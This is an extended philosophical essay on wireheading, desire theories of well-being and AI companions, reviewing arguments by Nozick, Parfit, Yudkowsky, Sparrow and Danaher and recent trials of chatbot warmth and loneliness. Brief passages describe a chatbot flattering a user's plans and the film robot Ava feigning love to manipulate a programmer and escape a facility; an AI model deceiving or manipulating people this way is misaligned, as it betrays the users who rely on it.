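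She still has to explain why people refuse. Some may worry about their dependants, although the scenario tells them not to. Others may dread the moment of plugging in and give it more weight than the years of pleasure that follow. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people prefer a real life to an equally happy simulated one partly for moral reasons. The real life contributes something to the world, but in their view this does not make it better for the person living it.

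Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. On this account, people could have learned to dislike illusions because illusions usually end badly, and the dislike might persist in an imaginary case where they are harmless. This is hard to test, because even a choice to give up pleasure is attributed to an unconscious desire for pleasure. Even if the account is true, it explains only where the desire for reality came from, which, as with sex and contraception, does not settle what a person wants now. Someone who learned to value real friendship because it made her happy may now want it for its own sake.

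The hedonist's reply is much stronger when the user is a hedonist too. She then gets what she wants, as a purely hedonist Anna does from her electrode, and is not wireheading by her own goals. This would not have satisfied Nozick, who thought contact with reality matters whether or not a person wants it. Lowe and Stenberg, in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories, which hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Bramble, in *The Experience Machine* (2016), also doubts that desire theories escape the problem.

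They may be right about what makes a life good, but a hedonist who is wrong about that could still get exactly what she wanted from the machine.

### Sharing the machine with friends

In most versions of the scenario, the user is alone. Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone the user cares about a coordinated part of the same illusion. He thought this was less objectionable but still not good enough, because people want a world that is both shared and real.

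How much company such a machine provides depends on who decides what people say. Nozick supposed that people in the machine make no real choices. Carla and her old friend might be in neighbouring tanks, each experiencing dinner with the other. If the machine writes both sides of the conversation, the friend feels as if she is offering sympathy, but she has not decided to offer it. The two have matching experiences without actually talking to each other.

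If the friends choose their own words and the machine only transmits them, Carla gets the company she wanted, much as she would on the telephone. The restaurant is fake, but her friend has heard about her week and chosen how to respond. If Carla had wanted to climb a mountain, even this machine would have given her only the feeling of climbing one.

Bramble also argued that the machine would not supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language and expressions. That was a reasonable description of the technology in 2016, but it misses the point of Nozick's thought experiment, in which the machine simulates these pleasures perfectly. Even if a friend's sympathy were simulated perfectly, no friend would have chosen to offer it.

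Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, compared two surveys that help show how much company matters. In the first, 140 people in the United States considered a permanent place in a machine that offered a vastly more enjoyable life, free of illness, with improved imitations of their favourite people. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same description, with the addition that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would never be in contact again. Of these, 68% said they should accept.

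The share refusing fell from 58% to 32%, so nearly half the resistance in the first survey seems to have depended on family and friends. The philosopher Basil Smith had similarly argued in 2011 that people who prefer their present lives may not be biased, but rationally holding on to things of value, such as particular people and places. If so, part of the effect that researchers attribute to status quo bias is loyalty or love.

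Neither survey tested a shared machine, through which people could reach their real friends. But the comparison suggests that about a quarter of people would accept imitations of their friends only once their real friends were gone.

In the first survey, the friends whom respondents would not leave were real, and the machine offered more enjoyable copies of them. Weijers's conclusion that people matter more to us than reality does is therefore too simple. People in the same survey who had felt depressed during the previous week were more likely to accept the machine, but this could be a chance result, because Weijers tested many predictors without correcting for their number.

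### Parfit's drug

Nozick's machine fails people who want real things because it gives them only the experience of having those things. Parfit's drug does satisfy the desire it creates. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. Parfit promises you ample supplies, so you never have to endure this pain. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

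In Parfit's example, a drug makes you want an injection every morning, and you always get one. You have no false beliefs about the drug, and it gives you no pleasure that could mislead you about how your life is going. You want the drug without liking it, as Berridge thinks Olds's rats may have wanted something without liking it, and the drug adds only this wanting to your life. Parfit still expected you to refuse the drug beforehand and regret the addiction afterwards.

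Parfit was testing theories of what is best for a person. His Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about experiences that the person can notice, while the Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about his own life. Nozick's deceived man wanted not to be deceived, so the deception makes his life worse on the Success Theory. On Preference-Hedonism, it makes no difference if he never notices.

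Neither theory counts every fulfilled wish as a benefit to the person who had it. Parfit describes feeling sympathy for a sick stranger, whom he never meets again, and wanting her to recover. If she recovers without his knowledge, his wish has come true, but it is implausible that this makes his own life go better.

### Single desires and whole lives

Either theory can give the wrong answer about the drug if it simply adds up desires. Parfit calls a theory Summative if it assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, according to their strength, and adds them up. Suppose your desire for the drug each morning has a strength of 10, and your wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2 each day. Fulfilling the first and frustrating the second leaves you 8 points better off every day, or 2,920 points in a year, so a Summative theory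 implies that Parfit benefited you by addicting you.

Parfit shows that the theory cannot be repaired by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Somebody in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it the sensation would not be painful. If the theory ignored such desires, it would imply that great pain cannot be bad for anyone.

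Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, those about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. You have already taken your morning desires for the drug into account in forming these preferences, so a Global theory does not count those desires again.

Parfit imagines choosing between fifty wonderful years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. If a day in the first life scores 100 points and a day in the second scores 1, the second life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit would still prefer the fifty years, and he thinks a theory of what is best for him should imply that they are better.

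The same distinction supports giving the 1986 patient's request for limits more weight than her demands for the stimulator, because only the request was about how her life as a whole should go.

### When the preference about the whole life changes too

Parfit assumed that the addict would always regret the addiction, but a drug could remove the regret too. You would then reject the addicted life before taking the drug and prefer it afterwards, and both would be preferences about your life as a whole.

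Parfit discusses conflicts of this kind using the example of a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He would never regret either choice, but if he would be only mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, he thinks the play gives him the better evening. Testing options by how glad people would be of them works well for evenings, but badly for a product that can strengthen people's preference for itself, because a drug that made its users extremely glad to be addicted would pass the test.

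Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) describes an extreme case in which minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You live in the real world with no false beliefs, and all your desires are fulfilled, but you lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy.

Forrester shows that neither of the obvious standards for judging a change of desire works. If we judge by the desires a person had before the change, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including giving up a childhood wish to be an astronaut. If we judge by the desires the person has afterwards, easily fulfilled desires are better than ambitious ones, and the best are those the world has already fulfilled, which leads to the desire machine.

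Many philosophers appeal instead to what a person would want if she were fully informed and rational. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, doubts that this solves the problem, since a fully informed person can still change which things she wants for their own sake. Forrester answers that some desires fit their objects better than others, as fear fits a real danger, and that fulfilling a better-fitting desire does a person more good. The desire machine would make you want every injustice that occurs, and those desires do not fit their objects.

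This gives the right verdict on the desire machine, but it requires a standard for desires that does not come entirely from the person who has them. Forrester accepts this and notes that the standard can still vary between creatures, since it is fitting for his dog to want dog food but not for him. In less extreme cases, people will disagree about which desires are fitting, and an outsider could use the idea to overrule almost any unusual taste. If a product has reversed someone's preference about her whole life, her own goals can no longer settle whether it was good for her. That does not excuse the product, because she objected to the change before it happened and did not consent to it.

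### Creating a demand without faking its satisfaction

The table adds a column to the four definitions of wireheading, for whether the technology creates the want that it goes on to satisfy.

| Case | Direct stimulation | Utility gap | Measurement channel | Tyler's split | Creates its own demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine, for someone who wants real friends | no, on a strict reading | yes | yes | fakes the input | no |
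| Experience machine, for a hedonist | no | no | no | neither | no |
| Shared machine in which friends choose their own words, for someone who wants their company | no | no | no | neither | no |
| Parfit's drug | no | no | no | neither | yes |
| The 1986 patient's stimulator | yes, on a loose reading | yes | yes | probably fakes the input | yes |

The first "no" depends on a fine distinction. Although the machine stimulates the brain with electrodes, it produces experiences, and those experiences satisfy the user in the ordinary way. The machine also creates no demand for itself. People enter because of wants they already have, and once inside they cannot crave the machine because they do not know they are in it.

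Parfit's drug does not count as wireheading under the utility-gap definition, even if we treat each morning's desire as a stand-in for what the addict wants overall. The definition requires a gap between reality and the agent's model of it, and the addict's model is accurate. He knows that he wants the injection, that he is getting it, and that he would rather not want it. Creating demand is therefore a separate fault from wireheading, and a product can have either fault without the other.

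Creating a desire and then satisfying it is also not always a fault. A child who takes piano lessons may come to want music every day, and Carla misses her old friend partly because they have spent so many evenings together. Both have strong desires that these experiences gave them, and neither is likely to want to lose them. Parfit's addict does want to lose his desire, which is why giving him the drug wrongs him even though it always satisfies that desire.

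Ben's chatbot could create demand in the same way if talking to it most evenings made him want to talk to it every evening. Fulfilling that new desire would not be wireheading if he wanted only the conversation and got it. But he would still have a complaint if, thinking about his evenings as a whole, he would rather not have acquired the desire.

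## The artificial partner built to suit its owner

Ben's chatbot serves many other users and adapts to him only partly. A partner designed entirely around one person's wishes would please that person far more reliably. In his 2009 essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such partners would be a terrible idea.

The essay starts from a remark in an online chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would greatly raise most people's standard of living. Yudkowsky took the remark seriously and thought that any grand vision of the future should be at least as much fun as the volcano lair, a test that surprisingly many fail. But he objected to the catgirls, by which he meant nonconscious romantic or sexual partners of either sex. He set conscious ones aside because creating them would raise a separate class of objections.

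### Lost complexity and entangled minds

Yudkowsky argued that romance is about the most complicated thing people do, and that anyone who thinks calculus is harder overlooks how much work brains do when people deal with each other. Love uses the same abilities as being kind to relatives, bargaining with allies and outwitting enemies. Sympathy also ties the partners' minds together, so each smiles when the other smiles and winces when the other winces. People who got the pleasure of romance from something without a mind would lose this complexity, and Yudkowsky counted that as a major loss, of the same kind as losing boredom or sympathy.

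He admitted that romance between humans often goes badly. Natural selection gave men and women conflicting reproductive interests, so most people are not what the other sex would most like them to be. But he thought that turning to artificial partners would be running away from the problem, and he imagined men and women ending up on opposite sides of the galaxy. He was willing to bet that a few psychological nudges to both sexes could solve 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population.

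This remedy is slightly surprising, because Yudkowsky was horrified by a similar idea. A friend had told him that he wanted to spend a million years with catgirls and, when warned that he would get bored, offered to modify his own brain so that he wouldn't. Yudkowsky's nudges might also change people's desires to fit what they can have. The main difference is that each person would still love somebody who has a mind and wasn't tailored to suit them.

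Yudkowsky's objection to the catgirl applies whether or not the catgirl is a wirehead device. Suppose a man wants uncomplicated pleasure, knows that his partner has no mind, and gets the pleasure he wanted. He is not wireheading under any of the four definitions, because he got what he wanted and got it through his senses. The objection still applies to him because it concerns what a good life contains. Yudkowsky wanted humankind to stay together, but could not quite argue that this wish should bind someone who does not have it.

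Complexity seems the weaker half of the argument. Custody battles are complicated too, and nobody wants to preserve them for that reason. A designer could also build complexity into an artificial partner. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a chess program really does try to win, and that the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. A well-designed catgirl, the reader argued, might likewise make life no simpler. But a chess program doesn't mind losing, and a designer cannot create entanglement without making a mind. The essay's better point is therefore that people may want to matter to someone else.

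Another reader asked whether a lover without a mind would be better or worse than involuntary celibacy. Yudkowsky's argument hardly applies to this case, because a person with no partner and no prospect of one has no romance to lose.

### What a wish for company is a wish for

A person who wants company may want to feel accompanied; to be listened to, advised and helped; or to have someone know her and care about her. Many people want a mixture, but an artificial partner does not serve these wishes equally well.

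*With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) quotes a testimonial for Replika, a companion chatbot, from a user who already has friends and family. He says his AI companion fills "some too quiet corners in my everyday life of urban solitude". A radio playing in the kitchen does this too, to a lesser degree. If he wants only the feeling of company, anything that produces the feeling gives him what he wants, and Anna's electrode would do as well as the chatbot.

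A chatbot can provide real listening and advice. Kaj Sotala, who works for a company that develops coaching chatbots, defended chatbots on this ground in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023). A good listener often says little, repeats the speaker's words and asks clarifying questions, which helps the speaker understand her own thoughts better. People also find it helpful to keep a journal, or to imagine giving their younger selves the understanding they lacked as children. Nobody else has to understand anything in these cases, and Sotala asks why a chatbot should have to.

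For someone who wants to sort out her thoughts, that seems right. But she can still be wrong about whether she is getting help. A chatbot that praised all her plans would make her feel well advised, and if she wanted good advice, she would feel satisfied without getting what she wanted. Human flatterers cause the same failure, so it doesn't depend on whether the adviser has a mind.

It is different for someone who wants to be cared for. Sotala quotes a man named Scott, whose chatbot, Sarina, asked him who in his life would be there for him. He realised that no one would, and Sarina said that she would be. He later said that he had "someone in my life to show me love", and that this helped him to support his wife. If nothing in Sarina knows or cares about Scott, he does not have what those words describe, even if he feels better and his marriage improves. Some people may not mind, but the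 philosopher Valerie Tiberius says in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that people value mutual care for its own sake, not just for what it gets them.

Sotala expects that people who need some kind of support from a human will probably know it already, because seeking it from a chatbot would frustrate them. This assumes that people can feel the difference between understanding and a good imitation. Sotala's examples are mixed. One lonely newcomer to a big city felt that someone finally understood her, then deleted the chatbot because she could tell that something was off. Scott reported no such frustration. Sotala also compares emotional needs to hunger, which stops occupying people's thoughts once they have eaten, but hunger can also fade without food, as it did for the man on the raft who felt fed by diet cola.

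The verdict also depends on what the person believes about the partner. The table assumes that the partner has no mind.

| What the person wants | If she knows the partner has no mind | If she believes it cares about her |
|---|---|---|
| To feel accompanied | She gets it, if the feeling survives the knowledge | She gets it, at least while the belief lasts |
| Listening, advice and help | She gets it if the help is good | She gets it if the help is good, but may trust bad advice too readily |
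| Someone who knows her and cares about her | She does not get it, and knows this | She feels that she has it, but does not |

### Whether loving a machine requires a mistake

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that an artificial companion does people little good unless they are mistaken about it. His main example was AIBO, a plastic robot dog that could express six "emotions" and understand up to 50 voice commands. Sony had sold about 90,000, and marketing material called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people.

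Sparrow argues that companionship means sharing an experience with someone who is also having it, as a dog on a walk is and the robot dog AIBO is not. He thinks people can love robot pets only if they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that the robot loves them back. He holds that we have a weak duty to see the world as it is, and that we breach it when a delusion leads us to devote time and energy to a worthless relationship. He judges designers who set out to encourage the delusion more harshly, likening them to people who would hook their grandparents up to an experience machine. He adds that if happiness need not rest on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give lonely old people antidepressants or opiates.

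The comparison with pills works only if the robot supplies nothing except a feeling. That was nearly true of AIBO, but a chatbot can also help Ben word a difficult message to his sister.

Sparrow's claim about unconscious belief is also hard to test. If a woman says she loves her robot as she would a real pet and knows it is a robot, he concludes that she must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. But people cry over characters in novels without showing any other sign of believing the characters exist. Not all Replika users fit his account either. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that about half of the users it studied attributed genuine humanlike qualities to their companion, as Sparrow would expect, while the others stayed aware that it was an AI. One 52-year-old man expressed love for his Replika but was "not ready" to believe that it really had thoughts and emotions.

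### Whether the love could be mutual

Scott wanted Sarina to love him back. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) asked what a robot would need for love to be mutual. They drew on three common ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, that each values the other as a particular individual, and that they are committed to each other. According to a University of Michigan account of these ideas, a good match would require the robot to have values, likes and dislikes of its own, and the human to live up to them. A partner built to suit its owner might seem a good match by design, but if it would have adored any buyer, its owner has nothing to live up to.

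An artificial partner would also struggle to value its owner as an individual. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, discuss the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system and later learns that it has similar relationships with thousands of other people. He is badly disappointed because he had hoped to be special to it. The owner may find it equally hard to see his partner as irreplaceable if he can order another. McKeever's *Online dating and love robots* considers whether "making things work" in a relationship might come to seem as outdated as having a kettle repaired.

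Commitment raises the question of whether the partner could leave. A wife who stays through a long illness shows her husband that she is committed, because she could have left. Nyholm and Frank relate all three ideas to the agency and free will that people attribute to human partners, and conclude that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but unlikely any time soon. Chatbots have become far better at conversation since 2017, but that does not show that they have anything to gain or lose by staying.

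### Danaher's defence of robot friends

The philosopher John Danaher thinks critics of robot friendship ask for more than human friendship provides. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he considered the Aristotelian ideal, in which friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Danaher pointed out that nobody can look into a friend's mind to check that all this is genuine. We can judge only by how our friends behave, so if a robot behaved as well as they do, he saw no good reason to deny that it was a friend. He thought the robots of 2017 did not yet behave well enough. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) went further and argued that robots can plausibly count as friends even by the Aristotelian ideal.

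We judge whether a friend cares by how they behave, but we also want the care itself. The family of Nozick's deceived man faked their affection perfectly, yet few people would want his life. If Ben discovered that his sister had been reading from a script for ten years, he would think that her affection had never been there, and he would not accept the script as an equal substitute.

Danaher and others, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, compare friends to actors because friends feign interest and tell white lies to keep up an impression. In *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, Coggins (2025) replies with sociological research on people who hide a stigmatised identity, such as a gay man who passes as straight at work. When he wants to make a friend, he tends to stop performing and tell the truth about his life. Coggins argues that friendship requires people to disclose facts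 about their own experience, and that a robot has had no experiences to disclose.

This is a good answer to the claim that friendship is a performance. But it may be too demanding as a strict requirement, since a man who has lost his memory can still have friends. The objection also depends on the robot having no inner life. Coggins takes that as settled for current machines, while Danaher argued that behaviour is the only way to tell whether a robot has one.

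Danaher considers his other reply by far the more important. Even if robots cannot meet the Aristotelian ideal, he argues, people can value them for pleasure or usefulness, and such relationships can be one-sided. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute, because it had saved their lives many times and they felt it had developed a personality. Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* proposes that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Both views suit people who want a feeling of company or some help. They are less useful to someone who wants to be cared for, because calling the relationship a lesser friendship does not provide that care.

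### Being a friend to something

Lott and Hasselberger agree that software does not love its users, but they think people overlook whether a user can be a friend to the software. Being a friend to someone means caring about that person's good for its own sake. They argue that an AI companion has no good of its own, because things can go well or badly for it only in relation to what people need from it. A user who understands this can't sensibly be its friend.

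*ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (Helton, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Helton holds that friends must care about each other for the other's sake, and that this must dispose each to look after the other. A person can be passionately attached to a chatbot and want to benefit it, but looking after it would be like servicing a car or storing records properly, which is real care but not for the thing's own sake. Helton argues that friendship takes more than the right attitude on one side, even if a person could have that attitude towards something that cannot benefit. She says friendship is valuable partly because it is reciprocal, so it needs someone on the other side who can be helped or hurt.

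Helton openly presumes that language models have no interests of their own. A commenter asked how she could be confident that they have no desires, since having desires might be enough for having interests. She replied that the human visual system also learns in complex ways, and nobody should attribute desires to it. Her example shows that complex learning is not enough for desire, but a system that learns in complex ways might still have desires for some other reason. She also suspects that desire requires feelings or sensory experience, which she thinks no language model has, and her argument fails if she is wrong about that.

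These arguments matter here because people want to give care as well as receive it. Sparrow observed that an animal's dependence on its owner makes the owner feel wanted. Some Replika users in *Digital Companionship* felt morally responsible for their companion, including some who did not attribute humanlike abilities to it. If one of them wants somebody to look after, and nothing in the chatbot can benefit from her care, she only feels as though she is looking after someone.

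Lott and Hasselberger also claim that the very idea of a tool for loneliness is misguided. That is too sweeping, because a hearing aid is a tool that can greatly ease a deaf man's loneliness by letting him follow the conversation at dinner. Their argument works better against tools that are meant to be friends themselves.

### If the partner were conscious

Sparrow says that his arguments would no longer apply if somebody gave a robot a real personality, and that there would then presumably be nothing wrong with befriending it. If Ben's chatbot were conscious, and knew and cared how his week had gone, his relief would accurately reflect somebody's care for him, as Carla's does after dinner with her friend.

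Consciousness alone would not be enough. In the film *Ex Machina*, which Nyholm and colleagues also discuss, a robot named Ava convinces a programmer that she is conscious and has romantic feelings for him, but she is manipulating him to escape from a research facility. A conscious partner could be indifferent to its owner or bored by him, and if its makers had trained it to sound loving regardless, he could learn very little about its feelings from what it said.

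A designer might try to solve this by making a mind that could not help loving its owner. Such a mind belongs to the class that Yudkowsky set aside. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that AIs capable of caring would be slaves to humans, and that slavery is incompatible with good friendship and perhaps with any friendship. One problem is that the owner can switch the partner off, which gives it a strong reason to please him, whatever it feels.

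Legal protection might remove that fear, but the partner might still adore him because a company had designed it to. Its desire to please him would be fulfilled every day, like the desire of Parfit's addict. But the addict had a life before the drug and can object because of what they wanted then. The partner had no earlier wishes for anyone to override, so it is harder to say whom the design has wronged.

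The design also doesn't prove that the love is fake. Evolution disposed parents to love whatever child they have, and people don't usually call a mother's love fake for that reason. But a mother can also be angry with her son, want things for herself, and come to love him for what he is like. A partner with the same freedom might turn down its owner's plans or tire of his stories. Without that freedom, it would be just as devoted to any other buyer, so its devotion would have little to do with who he is.

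Robot pets already raise a mild version of this problem. Sparrow noted that a real pet's demands are part of what makes its owner care about it, and that designers therefore programmed some robot pets to sulk or demand attention. But these demands make the robot less convenient, and convenience was one of its selling points. Sanwoolu makes a related point about romance in *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* (2026), warning that "love that costs nothing may well be worth the same". That seems too strong, because a kindness can be worth a lot even if it was easy to give. Sacrifice matters mainly as evidence that someone cares. A friend who listens until two in the morning when she has work the next day gives that evidence, but a chatbot's availability at that hour doesn't, because it never gets tired.

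### The user who knows

Many people who use AI companions think the AI has no mind and want its company anyway. In a 2025 University of Leeds thesis, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes users who believe they are friends with a robot from users who only imagine it. She considers the believers delusional and describes the others as playing an imaginative game.

Sotala's experience of Character.ai, a site where users talk to invented characters, was similarly playful. It felt like a writing exercise with a machine's help, partly because the site offered several possible replies and let the user pick one. Novelists have long interacted with their characters in a similar way. Philip Pullman described having to negotiate with his character Mrs Coulter before she would spend time in a cave, and nobody thinks he was deceived. Arguments about deception do not apply to someone who uses a companion this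 way. Yudkowsky's objection that only one mind is present could still be made, but it would apply equally to reading a novel alone.

The case is less innocent if the user wants something he knows the companion cannot give. Suppose Ben wants someone to care about him, knows that the chatbot does not, and opens it every night because it makes the wish stop hurting. He has no false beliefs, but he is closer to wireheading than a user who thinks her chatbot loves her, because Armstrong's definition requires manipulation. She has only responded to what seemed to be there, like the beetle on the bottle, and if anyone has manipulated her feelings, it is the company that designed the chatbot. Ben chooses the chatbot for its effect on his loneliness, and he still has no one who cares about him. Telling users the truth would correct her false belief, but it would not change what Ben is doing, since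 he already knows.

He may still be acting sensibly, just as people with a broken leg take painkillers knowing that the pills won't mend the bone. Sotala argues that a chatbot romance is probably worse than a human romance at its best but much better than one at its worst, and that some people have had such bad luck with dating that the realistic alternative is being alone. Like a painkiller that keeps someone from seeing a doctor, the chatbot becomes a problem if it stops someone from looking for a human partner.

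Sotala expects the opposite, because a person who is less desperate is less afraid of rejection and is better company on a date. A reply from later in 2023, *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated*, imagines a young man who tries an AI girlfriend after some early failures and stops looking for anyone else. A year later he leaves her, finds real women dull and unreliable by comparison, and eventually goes back. The reply gives about a 75% chance that unregulated AI partners will do damage on the scale of social media. Both outcomes probably happen to some people, but the support offered for them is a few anecdotes from Sotala and an invented example in the reply.

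## AI companions in use and what they do to their users

Several research groups have now measured what Sotala and the reply could only guess at, by randomly assigning people to talk to chatbots for weeks, following companion users for a year, and paying people to stop using AI. Most of these studies measure whether users become more or less lonely, and how to interpret the results depends on what loneliness does.

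### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger and thirst. He argued that early humans survived and raised children better in groups, so natural selection favoured people who felt bad when cut off from others. On this theory, loneliness indicates a shortage of good relationships and prompts a person to do something about it.

Isolation seems to make people crave company. In 2020 the neuroscientist Livia Tomova and colleagues at MIT reported that they had 40 adults spend ten hours alone, with no contact by phone or internet, and on another day go ten hours without food. After the isolation, participants said they craved company, and a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising. After the fast, the same region responded more strongly to pictures of food. People who had already been lonely for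 a long time reported weaker cravings for company.

That last result fits another part of Cacioppo's theory, that chronic loneliness makes people more alert to rejection and can keep them away from the company they need. Easing the loneliness might help someone in that state, even if it would stop someone else from calling a friend.

A chatbot could bypass the signal that loneliness provides, removing the feeling while the person still lacks companionship. It could act as a superstimulus, exaggerating warmth or attention and so drawing a stronger response than a friend does. Or it could provide ordinary satisfaction, because the person wanted a conversation and had one. A chatbot might do more than one of these, but we would expect each to have different effects.

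| Account | Loneliness just after use | Contact with people over the following weeks | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed signal | falls | falls, because people feel less need to seek it | loneliness stays low as contact falls, and rises if the chatbot is taken away |
| Superstimulus | probably falls | falls, because people seem dull beside the chatbot | users respond more strongly to the chatbot than to a friend |
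| Ordinary satisfaction | falls, if conversation was what the person lacked | need not change | users are still glad of the habit when they think it over |

### Relief after a conversation

The short-term relief from loneliness is fairly well established. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely just after using the companion.

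All three accounts predict this, so it can't decide between them. The comparison with a person is impressive, but the other person in an experiment is usually a stranger, whereas Carla had dinner with an old friend. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help them, which is weak evidence against the superstimulus account, since it would lead us to expect a strong attraction in advance.

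Longer trials have mostly found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial with 981 people over four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with two styles of voice, and personal conversations with other kinds. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether using one at all makes people lonelier.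 MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have come first.

Two other experiments did find lasting differences, in opposite directions. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial in which people who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counselling and health education. The Replika users followed a plan that included psychological assessments and regular reports on their emotions, so the plan may explain some of the difference.

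Fortune (2026) reports an experiment from CESifo, a Munich-based research network, with 12,365 French adults. Half of them held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They thought these conversations went better than ones with a human would have, yet the experiment found that the chatbots left people lonelier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots bypass the loneliness signal, because people whose loneliness had been switched off should have reported less of it. However, an experiment this large can detect effects too small to matter much to any one person.

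### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most informative trials varied how warm the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an ordinary language model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences and taking a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model ran made it warmer, and subtracting it made it more formal. They used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the unmodified model.

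The two main trials had 3,534 participants, all adults in the UK. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Each person was also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without access to summaries of earlier conversations.

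After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, partly because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

Participants grew sadder at parting while the warm versions became less appealing. Each Friday, they rated how far they agreed that they felt sad because the week's conversations were over. Agreement was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Participants' sense of being connected to and understood by the AI fell by about 1.7 points a week.

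None of this made a detectable difference to people's health. After a month, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and by 0.05 in social health (loneliness and social connection). The margins of error rule out differences much larger than an eighth of a standard deviation. Warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation by about 3 points more than cold ones, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

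People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this difference more likely reflects a missed benefit than a direct harm. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had not changed. However, people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

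If warmth had bypassed the loneliness signal, the warm group should have felt less lonely at the end, and it did not. But the participants were members of the public who were paid to talk for ten minutes a day. That may be too little to relieve loneliness for long, and people who seek out an AI companion because they are lonely may respond differently.

### Why more warmth was not better

Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth rather than at the maximum. This counts against a simple superstimulus account, in which a more exaggerated cue always draws a stronger response. It doesn't rule out every superstimulus account, since Baerends and Drent's gulls were also wary of the largest dummy eggs, and peak shift predicts that responses will fall if a cue is exaggerated too far.

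To call the moderately warm version a superstimulus, we would also need to know how it compares with a conversation with a friend, which nobody in these trials rated on the same scale. It may have been warmer than any friend, or it may just have had the manners people expect of pleasant company. In the second case, participants were choosing a better conversation partner, as they might at a party.

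### Wanting the AI more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as wanting separating from liking, the two processes that Berridge distinguished in rats. They estimated whether each participant's liking (how likeable and engaging they rated the AI) and wanting (the Friday sadness) had risen or fallen over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Kirk and colleagues' description | Share of participants |
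|---|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| fell | fell | aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| rose | fell | healthy satiation | 13.8% |
| fell | rose | signs of dependency | 23.0% |

These shares come from the revised paper. In the first version, from December 2025, liking and wanting rose together for 44.8% of people, while 23.4% wanted the AI more but liked it less.

The largest group fits the pattern of ordinary satisfaction, since people usually miss something more as they enjoy it more. The 23% look more like a very mild version of the 1986 patient, who kept demanding a stimulator that was making her miserable. If the label is right, within a month this 23% began to show a pattern associated with addiction.

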